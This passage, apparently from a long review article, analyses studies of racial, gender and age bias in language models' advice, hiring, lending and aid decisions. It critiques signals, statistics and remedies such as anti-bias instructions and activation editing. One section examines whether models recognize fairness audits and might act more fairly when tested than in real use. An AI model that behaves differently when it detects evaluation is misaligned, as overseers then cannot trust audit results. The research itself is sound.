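| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, three lists | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
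| Earlier conversation, two collections | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The rates for names are far below those in earlier experiments, where models usually identified the intended race more than 90% of the time. One reason could be that these prompts gave no surname. The models were also told to use clues such as phrasing, cultural references and health concerns, with no mention of names, and to choose whichever race was more plausible in the US population if they were unsure. Recognition also depended on which names were used. GPT-5.2 identified the intended race in 35.6% of prompts with names from a list that includes Jamarcus and Tyquan, but in 8.6% with a list whose Black names include Byron, Naomi and Wanda.

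If these low rates are accurate, the dilution formula from the Claude 2.0 experiment predicts that names have almost no effect. With the most recognizable list, Llama classified 11.5% of the Black names and fewer than 2% of the White names as Black. Names would then have about a tenth of the effect of stating race, which fits the ratios close to 1. Dilution can't explain why some signals reversed the direction of the effect.

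OLMo never classified a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. It recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in African American English. The model may be reacting to the language itself rather than to the user's race, a possibility that the matched guise experiments also left open. But OLMo missed the user's race in a third of the prompts that stated it outright, so its classifications are a poor guide to what it can detect.

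### Inferred race, signaled race and reading level

Next, the researchers used a regression to find out what the models were responding to:

answer = question effect + a × (model infers Black) + b × (signal is Black) + c × (reading level) + error

The question effect allows for the fact that some questions get a "yes" or a high salary more often than others. Reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school grade needed to understand a text, which rises with longer sentences and longer words. For salary advice, the estimates were:

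| Model | Model infers Black | Signal is Black | Each additional grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Reading level had a significant effect in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race did in seven. Wherever inferred race was significant, its coefficient was larger than that of signaled race. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior follows the race they infer more closely than the race the researchers meant to signal.

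However, the coefficient of inferred race does not isolate a causal effect, because the inference results from the signal and the researchers did not assign it at random. A model may infer that a user is Black mainly from the most distinctive names, which may also suggest a lower social class, and the coefficient would then include the response to class. The models also inferred race from nearly every statement but from few names, so part of the coefficient may reflect the difference between stating race and signaling it.

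Two further results show that the estimate depends heavily on how the regression is set up. For OLMo's legal advice, inferring that the user was Black lowered the chance of a "yes" by 1.7 percentage points before the researchers added reading level to the regression, but raised it by 4.8 points afterward. For Llama, in a regression on the dialect prompts alone and without the question effects, inferring that the user was Black was associated with a salary $11,057 lower. The most likely reason is that Llama guessed "Black" more often when the question described a poorly paid job, so the question influenced both the guess and the salary.

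### Earlier conversation as a signal

Kearney and colleagues had the idea of putting earlier conversations in front of advice questions. They used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and people who had reported their own demographics. They put each conversation before each question and measured how the answers of two models, one from the Llama 3 family and one from the Qwen3 family, varied with the user's group.

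In some areas of advice, the answers for Black and White users differed significantly on more than half of the questions. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, but the largest average gap was only just over $400. With thousands of conversations, even a small difference can be statistically significant. For medical and legal advice, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to show.

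Some participants chose their own subjects, and the rest chose what to say about their values or a controversial topic. Groups may therefore differ in what they discussed as well as in how they wrote. Nearly all the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users could reflect region rather than race. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only Americans.

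In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and a second collection of conversations. In each case, they compared the two groups that differed most. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50. Individual conversations had a much larger effect, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

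The models could hardly have been responding to groups they recognized. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess the demographics of PRISM users, it was right about ethnicity in 68.4% of cases, while always guessing the most common ethnicity would have been right in 73.2%. Of seven attributes, it did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read demographics from the internal states of two of the tested models. These mostly did better than chance in the later layers, but not by much.

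The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the other features examined, which included emotions and ease of reading. Differences in topic can produce a gap between groups. Suppose that a conversation about job hunting raises the recommended salary by $2,000, and that 30% of men's conversations and 20% of women's are about job hunting. Men would receive recommendations $200 higher on average, even if the model never inferred anyone's gender. The topic works as a proxy, like the criminal records in the hiring example.

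The gap would still affect real users, but teaching the model to ignore gender would not close it. The model's salary advice would have to stop depending on an unrelated conversation, and that change would also help users whose group does no worse on average.

### Six signals and seven models

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared names, statements and earlier conversations on a wider range of tasks. Users asked for advice and for help writing about political issues. They also asked whether medical claims were true and whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Names and statements appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before that message), and the conversations were either real or written by a language model. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1,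 gave 10.5 million responses.

The correlations between signals ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, higher than most that Tonneau and colleagues found. But Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves rather than their shifts from a baseline. A model will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier however it learns the user's race, so the answers correlate even if each signal changes them differently. For salaries, the correlations were all above 0.98.

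The comparisons between groups varied much more with the signal. The researchers tested 24 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute (age, gender or race). Statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, real conversations in nine, and names in the system prompt in one. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a user's statement about race or gender as a request to tailor the answer.

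The direction of the difference sometimes depended on the signal too. In the questions about disputes, the researchers measured how often a model agreed with the verdict of Reddit users. When earlier conversations signaled race, the models often agreed less with the verdict if the user was White and more if the user was Black. When the prompt stated race, the pattern reversed.

Studies conflict in a similar way on age. When the prompt stated the user's age, the models that Weeber and colleagues tested recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and more often advised them to see a doctor. Kearney and colleagues used conversations with people of different ages and found the opposite on both questions, but they tested different models. A stated older age might suggest experience and health problems that a conversation with an older person may not.

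The nine significant results for real conversations should be interpreted cautiously. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and tested significance as if every response were independent. A few unusual conversations could make two groups look different, just as a few unusual names could. Because topics affect advice so strongly, five conversations are probably too few to represent a group.

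Counting significant results can also exaggerate the contrast between signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 models, several in more than one configuration, on patients whose race and sex the prompt either stated or signaled by name. None of its 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study. With a more lenient correction within each model, six comparisons were significant, all from prompts that stated race and all favoring Black patients.

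DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's on a ten-point scale when the prompt stated race, and 0.14 points higher when only a name signaled it. Only the first result passed the lenient test, but the two are almost the same size, so the test results don't show that stating race has an effect that names don't have.

The study also shows how a single name can create a false result. When names signaled identity, one version of Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were only 0.01 points higher than those for the second name, Todd Walsh.

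### Descriptions in place of names

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced names with short descriptions. "Person A has wrinkles" signals that the person is old, and a sentence about praying five times a day signals that the person is Muslim. The researchers started with 140 candidate descriptions and kept the 60 for which people agreed well enough on the group. No description of race passed this check, so the study covers only age, gender, region, religion, wealth and caste.

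The questions come from an existing test of stereotypes. In the ambiguous ones, two people appear in a short scene, and the model has to say which of them, for example, has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The bias score is

share of answers that name a person × (2 × share of those that fit the stereotype − 1)

A score of 0 means no lean in either direction, and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. For eight models with public weights, the average score was 0.05 when the text stated the group and 0.31 when a description implied it. The models answered "unknown" 87% of the time when the group was stated and 27% when it was implied. With irrelevant descriptions, such as owning a blue pen, they answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the content of the descriptions must have caused the change.

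The score depends on how often a model names a person instead of answering "unknown", and on how often that answer fits the stereotype. With stated groups, 13% of answers named a person, so a score of 0.05 means that about 69% of those answers fit the stereotype. With descriptions, 73% named a person, and a score of 0.31 means that about 71% of those fit it. The 69% and 71% are approximate because they are calculated from averages over models and attributes. They suggest that descriptions made the models guess much more often, but that the guesses were hardly more stereotyped. This result can't be applied directly to hiring, because a model deciding on a job application normally can't answer "unknown".

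Three commercial models showed less bias. GPT-5-mini also guessed much more often when descriptions implied the group, but its bias score fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.09. Among the eight open models, average scores with descriptions ranged from 0.60 for caste to nearly zero for gender in several models.

Descriptions may also give a model information relevant to the answer beyond group membership. For example, describing someone as homeless conveys more than that the person belongs to a poor group. Vedula and colleagues removed questions where a description directly bore on the answer, but a weaker connection could remain. Some questions in the stated-group condition also used names, so the study compares descriptions with a mixture of labels and names. In one example from the paper, a model declined to answer both when the text called a person Muslim and when it used the name Mohammed,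 but gave a stereotyped answer when the text described how often the person prays.

### Do names and statements give the same results?

Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, cite earlier research as showing "homogeneity" between prompts that state an attribute and prompts that imply it, but their example doesn't support this. In that study, GPT-4 ranked applicants for medical residencies and favored Black and Hispanic candidates for several specialties when their résumés stated their race. The preference was much weaker when only a last name signaled race.

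They asked four models to invent profiles of people, including each person's politics and religion. For politics, most results were similar whether the prompt stated the group or used a name. But GPT-4o mini made nearly everyone liberal, so neither kind of prompt could change its answers much. Cohere's Command R+ gave more varied answers. It made 60% of people conservative when the prompt called them White, but 14% when the prompt only gave them White names.

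The religion results show that a list of names meant to signal race can also signal religion. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with White names Jewish and 46% of those with Black names Muslim. Llama 3.1 70B made 24% of the people with White names rabbis.

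## Rating, ranking and whether the model recognizes the test

Some audits ask a model to score one applicant, while others ask it to choose between two or rank several. If the question format affects which group a model favors, two audits could reach opposite conclusions about the same model using the same names. This might explain part of the disagreement among the résumé audits.

### Sorting words and assigning roles

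At the end of 2023, GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave it questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain the answer, and it replied "not enough info" 98% of the time. They also gave it the 70 decisions from the Claude 2.0 experiment. When the text stated race, GPT-4 said "yes" for 90.8% of Black people and 89.2% of white people. When names conveyed race, it said "yes" for 88.5% of Black people and 88.9% of white people.

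People who say they believe in equality can still act on stereotypes. Psychologists study this with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. Participants typically respond faster when the test pairs a marginalized group with unpleasant words. Bai and colleagues turned this into a word association test for language models. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels after each. The score is

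bias = share of label A's words that fit A's stereotype + share of label B's words that fit B's stereotype − 1

In one run, GPT-4 had to label 14 school subjects "girl" or "boy", and it gave each label to seven. Five of the "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were in science and mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern.

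The researchers tested 21 stereotypes on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For race, the result depended almost entirely on whether the labels were words or names:

| Labels and words to match | Average of eight models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Black and White names, with pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.03 | 0.00 |
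| Women's and men's names, with words about home and career | 0.36 | 0.76 |

One likely reason is that the models didn't recognize the names as racial. Bai and colleagues give Johnson as an example of a Black name and Miller as a White one, but Johnson isn't among the few common surnames that belong mostly to Black people. The word "black" is ambiguous because the list doesn't specify that the labels refer to people, and English has many phrases in which the color black stands for something bad.

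A score of 1.00 is also less extreme than it sounds. In a second wording of the test with Black and White names, GPT-4 averaged −0.05 over 50 runs, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.22. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.96, which is possible on a scale from −1 to 1 only if nearly every run scored close to one end or the other. GPT-4 evidently gave the pleasant words to one name and the unpleasant words to the other, but its choice of which name got the unpleasant words was close to random. The average score therefore measures how consistently a model gives the same group the unpleasant words, and is only weak evidence of how strong the association is.

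In the second test, a model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each of them one of two roles, such as an executive job and a secretarial job. The score is the share of runs in which the person from the marginalized group gets the worse role, so 50% is an even split. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 gave the lower-status job to the candidate with the Black name in 70% to 80% of runs, depending on the wording, and to the candidate with the Arab name in 64% to 74%.

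Each of those figures comes from 50 runs, so the margin of error is about 13 points. The wording mattered more for other models. Claude 3 Sonnet gave the Black candidate the lower job in 82% of runs with one wording, 28% with another and 88% with a third, so an auditor who used only the second would have reported a preference for Black candidates. The model also writes the profiles before it assigns the jobs, so it may already have described one candidate as more of an executive, much as the models in the Bocconi study wrote different résumés for men and women.

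When GPT-4 took both tests in one prompt, a one-point higher word score was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a stereotyped decision. But the decision reused the groups and words from the word test, so GPT-4 may have been staying consistent with what it had just written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap limits how far the correlation generalizes to other decisions.

### Why forced choices show more

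Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4 consider one person at a time. It wrote one profile and answered "yes" or "no" to a single role for that person. In the test of racial names and jobs, it answered "yes" at least 92% of the time for every combination of name and job, which left almost no room for a gap between names. The same model had clearly favored White names for the better job when it could give each job to only one person.

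A small preference can produce both results. Suppose a model's internal score for the White candidate's fitness for the executive job averages 8.0 on a ten-point scale, and its score for the Black candidate averages 7.9. If it answers "yes" for any score above 5, it approves both. If it must pick one, and each score varies independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, it picks the White candidate 76% of the time. A forced choice can thus reveal a preference that a yes-or-no question hides, but a 76% selection rate doesn't mean the preference is large.

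Whether rating or ranking is more realistic depends on the decision. An employer with one vacancy and several good applicants has to choose among them, so a slight preference could decide who gets the job. A lender that approves everyone above a cutoff doesn't have to choose between applicants.

Questions about one person at a time can still reveal a strong bias, as long as the answers aren't almost all "yes". When a scenario about a children's drawing competition stated the child's race, GPT-4 agreed to give an unpleasant theme to a white child 13% of the time and to a Black child 62% of the time.

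Bai and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have amplified bias in comparisons, because human raters also make comparisons. But they didn't test this, and the raters compare two answers to the same prompt, which is quite different from comparing two people.

### Rating and ranking requests for aid

When Bai and colleagues made the question relative, they also offered two roles, so more than the form of the question changed. Lukk (2026) kept the materials the same in *FairFund-Bench*. He wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on real crowdfunding campaigns, and signed them with names that signal race and gender. He chose names that people had rated as suggesting similar competence and diligence, which removes some of what names usually signal besides race.

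Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, either rated one appeal from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. Compared with claimants with White names, the others did as follows:

| Names | Rating one at a time, in points | Ranking side by side, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

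Lukk concludes that the format changes the direction of bias, but only the results for Asian names support an actual reversal. The ranking penalty for Hispanic names is not statistically significant, and Black names lost their advantage without being penalized. Even for Asian names, the rating advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. The effects are also tiny, since a penalty of 0.067 positions would mean losing one place in about one ranking in fifteen.

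How models divided money depended on whether the comparison was obvious. In what Lukk calls transparent sets, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave every claimant the same amount in every set. In disguised sets, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the pairings so that every racial group had every story equally often. Equal splits fell to 2% of the disguised sets that varied race, and the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121.

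Part of that rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps and ignored their direction, so random variation can only increase the average. A model that always splits the money equally produces no such variation. With 120 disguised sets per model, if each claimant's amount varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to race or story, noise alone would create an average gap of about $50. The ranking results keep the direction and show a smaller change. Vohra and Ravikiran calculated from Lukk's data that the penalty for Asian names was 0.050 positions in transparent sets and 0.075 in disguised ones, a 50% increase, compared with a more than threefold rise in the average gap.

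### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators monitor. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases from *AgentFairBench* and paired each with all 40 of Lukk's names, which were the only signal of race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40,726 requests. Each request asked a model to rate one application from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision on it, or rank four applications.

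The researchers' most important test, chosen before they collected data, was whether Black job applicants do better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They found no reversal, but the interval is too wide to rule one out.

The 36 planned comparisons with the reference group covered four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names), three kinds of decision and three forms of question. None was significant after correction. At the usual 5% level, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so the correction requires either the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0014 or several small p-values together.

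Two of the rating results came fairly close to significance. Black names raised the rating by 0.047 points in hiring (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and by 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending estimate is about three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.002. Had the researchers tested only lending, they would have reported a significant preference for Black names. The triage estimate was 0.003. The results are compatible with a small advantage for Black names in ratings, about half of what Lukk found for aid, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept this as possible.

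An advantage of 0.047 points would arise if about one application in twenty got a rating one point higher with a Black name than with a White one. In the yes-or-no decisions on job applications, the callback rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for White names, which was not a significant difference. Having the models submit their decisions through software functions, as an automated hiring system might, made no detectable difference.

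### Ruling out larger effects

A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran used two methods to tell these apart.

One check was to plant a disparity of known size in the triage rankings and see whether the analysis found it. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The analysis can therefore be trusted to find large disparities, but not ones as small as those Lukk reported. The researchers also did not measure whether the models noticed what the names imply about race, and planting a disparity doesn't show this.

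The stronger method is an equivalence test. Where an ordinary test checks whether the interval around an estimate excludes zero, here the researcher first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within that distance of zero. If it does, the researcher can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

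For hiring ratings, the estimate is 0.047 with a standard error of 0.023. The 90% interval is

0.047 ± 1.645 × 0.023, or about 0.01 to 0.085

The interval lies within ±0.090, which narrowly excludes an advantage as large as the one Lukk found for Black names. It also excludes zero, which suggests that there is an effect, but one smaller than the margin.

The first sample of hiring rankings was far too small, and the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing its result. They disclose this and had fixed the margin beforehand. The estimate from the enlarged sample is 0.008 positions (90% interval about −0.04 to 0.05). The table shows where the data exclude effects as large as Lukk's. The detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, the size that an experiment finds 80% of the time.

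| Effect of Black names | Standard error | Detectable effect | Margin | Effect of that size excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating, lending | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring, first sample | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, hiring, enlarged sample | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.067 | Yes |
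| Ranking, lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | 0.067 | No |

In lending and triage, a ranking penalty of the size Lukk found could exist without this experiment having detected it.

Even for hiring, the enlarged sample bounds only the effect of Black names, so it doesn't exclude a penalty for Asian ones. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margin from Lukk's ranking penalty for Asian names, 0.067 positions, because it was the largest ranking effect Lukk reported. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black names. The bound also applies to names and not to perceived race, which could have a larger effect if the models missed what some of the names imply.

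Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's aid appeals to their own five models. The estimates were in the same direction as his, with +0.193 points for Black names in ratings and −0.064 positions for Asian names in rankings, but both intervals included zero. The researchers suggest that something about the aid appeals produces the reversal. It may matter as much that Lukk required a strict order while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so their models never had to put one of two equal applications first. Forcing that choice could explain part of the ranking penalty Lukk found, just as the forced choice between two jobs brought out a preference in GPT-4.

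### The advantage of coming first

The application listed first in a disguised set of four ranked, on average, 0.11 positions higher than its quality would predict (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine rankings. The effect of coming first was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest effect of any demographic group was 0.049. Vohra and Ravikiran emphasize this contrast, but the difference is not statistically significant. On this evidence, position matters about as much as race or gender, and possibly more.

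Presentation order affected Rozado's models when they chose between two people, and it affects models in other experiments too. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models decide who should receive scarce academic resources, and found that order affected the choices of the smaller open models more than those of the large commercial ones.

Both Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order of applicants so that position couldn't favor any group, but an employer might not. Six of the ten Black names in these experiments have the surname Washington, so these applicants would nearly always come near the end of an alphabetical list. A model that favored applicants near the start would then rank Black applicants lower on average, even if it didn't respond to race.

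Neither of two new wordings of the instructions had a detectable effect on the racial gap when the researchers compared ratings of the same résumés. The raw averages showed a far larger gap than in the main experiment, with Black names rated more than 0.4 points lower than White names under each new wording. This happened because a mistake in the schedule that assigned names to résumés had put Black names on weaker résumés in this part of the experiment. Under the original wording, those résumés averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the résumés with White names.

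### Why identical applications tie

When the four applications in a set were identical except for names from four racial groups, the five models always gave all four the same rank. The models Lukk tested similarly split money equally. He considers whether they behave well because they detect an audit, learned the right response from similar tests in their training data, or treat people equally because the appeals give no reason to do otherwise.

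Lukk argues that the behavior is specific to race and gender, because his models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the need. But many people consider the cause a reason to treat people differently. On average, someone who had been laid off received $469 more than someone who had quit.

Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, giving the models sets of four applications that were identical except for an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, with all the names from one racial and gender group. The models tied these every time too. When the applications differed in quality, the models never tied all four, whether or not the names came from different racial groups. Their equal treatment of identical applications is therefore not a special response to race.

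These ties don't show how a model would treat Black and White applicants in practice, where no two applications are identical. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and the texts gave no reason to rank one applicant above another. Lukk's instructions did not allow ties, but some models still tied claimants in 6.8% of the identical sets that varied race and 13.6% of those that varied gender, which made those answers invalid. In the remaining sets, the models had to make up an order.

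The problem arises only when the versions appear in the same request. In most résumé audits, including the one with fourteen models, each request contains one candidate, so nothing in it shows that another candidate has the same qualifications.

### Recognizing a test

A model that recognizes an audit might behave more fairly than it would in ordinary use. To find out how often models recognize an audit, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five options, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in the other it answered in its own words.

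| What the request contained | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness or bias test, own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

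With different applications, the recognition rate was 70% when the question listed options and 2% when it was open-ended. The higher figure is unreliable. The requests in the last row didn't compare demographic groups, but the models still called three quarters of them fairness tests when the list of options suggested it. The open-ended question may miss some recognition, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored the answers by keyword search without checking that method against human judgment. The true rate for disguised sets is probably between the two figures, and nearer the lower one.

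Models also differed widely in how often they identified a fairness test. When given multiple-choice options, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 called every disguised set a fairness test, while Qwen3.5 did so for a third of them. For a request with a single application, the rate ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini, though at most 2% of answers to the open question mentioned a fairness test.

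Models seem to recognize the repetition of the same text, since they were equally likely to suspect a bias test when only a hobby varied. Every set of identical applications looked like a test and ended in a tie, so these data can't show whether recognition causes the ties. Researchers could test this by telling a model that a disguised set is a fairness audit and checking whether its rankings change. Models also answered the question about purpose in a new session, after ranking the applicants, so a correct answer doesn't show that they took the test into account when ranking.

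When two of the models reasoned before answering, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but the rate at which they recognized the audit hardly changed (64% without reasoning and 62% with it). At least for those two models, reasoning didn't reduce the advantage by making the audit more obvious.

Stating an applicant's race could reveal the test to a model even when the applications differ. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) argue that models learn in training to be careful when they see labels such as "Hispanic woman", because fairness tests use such labels. They gave models everyday moral dilemmas and recorded whether demographic information moved the decision toward or away from the option better for the person described. When they replaced the labels with first names associated with a group, most models' decisions shifted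 against that person.

Dilution could produce the same result, because models sometimes misread names. If a label moves decisions in a person's favor, names will move them less far, and the difference counts as a shift against the person. The direction of the shift therefore doesn't show that models treated the label as a sign of a test. A majority of models shifting one way is also weak evidence without the actual numbers, since with an odd number of models, chance alone would produce a majority in that direction half the time. The measure also compares decisions about a person with and without demographic information, so it would count an equal shift against every group, even though that would leave the gap between Black and white people unchanged. Shafiei and colleagues leave open whether their results predict how models behave when names or dialect convey identity in real use.

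## Instructions, redaction and activation editing as remedies

An employer whose model favors some applicants over others can add an anti-bias instruction to the prompt, redact the applications before the model reads them, or edit the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). These remedies act at different points, so they may well work differently on stated attributes than on signaled ones.

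An instruction depends on the model detecting the attribute and discounting it, which is harder when the model must infer the attribute from a name. The instruction should therefore remove no larger a share of the gap when names signal race than when the text states it.

Redaction removes particular words, such as a stated race or a name. It hides the applicant's group completely if those words are the only sign of it, but it leaves any other signs in place.

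Activation editing changes how the model represents a demographic attribute. If a model represents "Black" the same way whether the prompt contains that word or signals it through a name or a college, one edit should work in all three cases. Editing the representation of race would not affect the model's response to the text itself, such as a preference for formal wording.

### One remedy on stated attributes and on signals

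Few experiments test the same remedy on both stated and signaled demographics. The claim that remedies work when demographics are stated but fail when they are signaled therefore rests mostly on comparing separate studies, which also differ in their models, tasks and prompts. The few direct comparisons show more mixed results.

Vedula and colleagues tried several remedies on their questions about two people, where the correct answer is "unknown" and a group is either stated or implied by a description. One remedy was an instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes. Another added five worked examples to that instruction. These are the average bias scores of the eight open models (the stated scores with a remedy are calculated from the reported gaps):

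| | Group stated | Group implied |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Instruction | about 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Instruction and examples | about 0.02 | 0.06 |

The instruction removed 59% of the bias when descriptions implied the group and roughly 40% when the text stated it. The 40% figure is uncertain because the scores are so small, but the result doesn't support the idea that instructions work less well when the group is signaled rather than stated. More bias remained with descriptions because there was more to begin with. The reduction ranged from 38% in Llama 3.1 8B to 90% in Qwen3-32B.

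The examples worked mainly by teaching the models to answer "unknown", which they did 89% of the time when groups were implied, up from 27%. By the scoring formula, about 77% of the remaining guesses fit the stereotype, compared with 71% before. The bias score for caste fell from 0.60 to 0.23, while the scores for gender, region, religion and wealth fell to 0.04 or less. A model that has to accept or reject an applicant can't answer "unknown".

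Gerszberg and colleagues tested a reminder about diversity in hiring, and it didn't reliably help, whether names signaled gender or pronouns made it explicit. With pronouns, the reminder strengthened the evidence of a gender difference in six of the seven models. For GPT-3.5, the p-value fell from 0.26 to practically zero with the same number of résumés and names. The reminder may have prompted the models to favor some candidates, so this is a poor test of instructions simply to be neutral.

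The third comparison concerns activation editing. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models invented university and job applications. Each application listed a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters, and a name that signaled race. Another version of the university application replaced the name with a final sentence such as "They are also White".

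They looked for a subspace, a part of the model's internal state, that carries the effect of the name. Let h be the state while the model reads one applicant's file, s the state for another applicant, and P the operation that extracts the part inside the subspace. The edited state is

h′ = (h − P h) + P s

so the first applicant keeps everything outside the subspace and receives the second applicant's values inside it. A search procedure adjusted the subspace until this swap changed the decision in the same way as swapping the names would. In Google's Gemma 2B, the best subspace for admissions predicted the result of a name swap 85% of the time, in a test where guessing would be right about half the time.

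To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced P h with its average over all applicants. They calculated a bias score by taking the standard deviation of the four decisions for each set of qualifications (one per racial group, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), averaging over all sets and multiplying by 100. The score is 0 if the decisions never vary with race and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma scored 13.5 before the edit, which means that the decision depended on the name for roughly three in ten sets of qualifications.

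| Gemma 2B, admissions | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, no edit | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% | 13.5 |
| Names, edit learned from names | 60% | 63% | 62% | 58% | 5.8 |
| Names, edit learned from stated race | 70% | 66% | 69% | 73% | 4.4 |
| Stated race, no edit | 68% | 57% | 71% | 19% | 22.3 |
| Stated race, edit learned from names | 73% | 76% | 78% | 69% | 4.8 |

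Before any edit, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names but only 19% of those described as White. This is one of the largest reversals between names and stated demographics in any of these experiments. Misread names can't explain it, but the odd last sentence stating the applicant's race might, because "They are also White" sounds like part of the case for or against the applicant.

Both edits seem to reduce bias in the form they weren't learned from, but the evidence is convincing only for the edit learned from stated race. When Nguyen and Tan averaged the model's entire state at that point instead of just the subspace, the bias score for stated race fell almost as far as it had with the edit learned from names, to 5.1. The edit learned from names therefore did little more than this much cruder one. The edit learned from stated race did clearly better on names than the cruder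 edit, though it raised the overall acceptance rate by 12 percentage points. The results for the second model, Llama 3.2 3B, can't be used to check these findings because its published acceptance rates for stated race are identical to those for names, which suggests a copying error.

### When instructions stop working

Instructions had greatly reduced Claude 2.0's preferences on the 70 short decision questions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions are still enough when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They gave models real IT résumés, changing only the name, pronouns and email address, and asked whether to interview the candidate.

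Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, adapted from the Claude 2.0 experiment, warned of legal consequences for discrimination in either direction. The third told the model to check its assumptions and the job requirements for anything that might exclude protected groups, and the fourth was a long statement on equal opportunity. The simple version of the prompt contained little beyond the instruction and the résumé. The realistic version added a company's name, text about its culture from its careers page, and sometimes the job's location.

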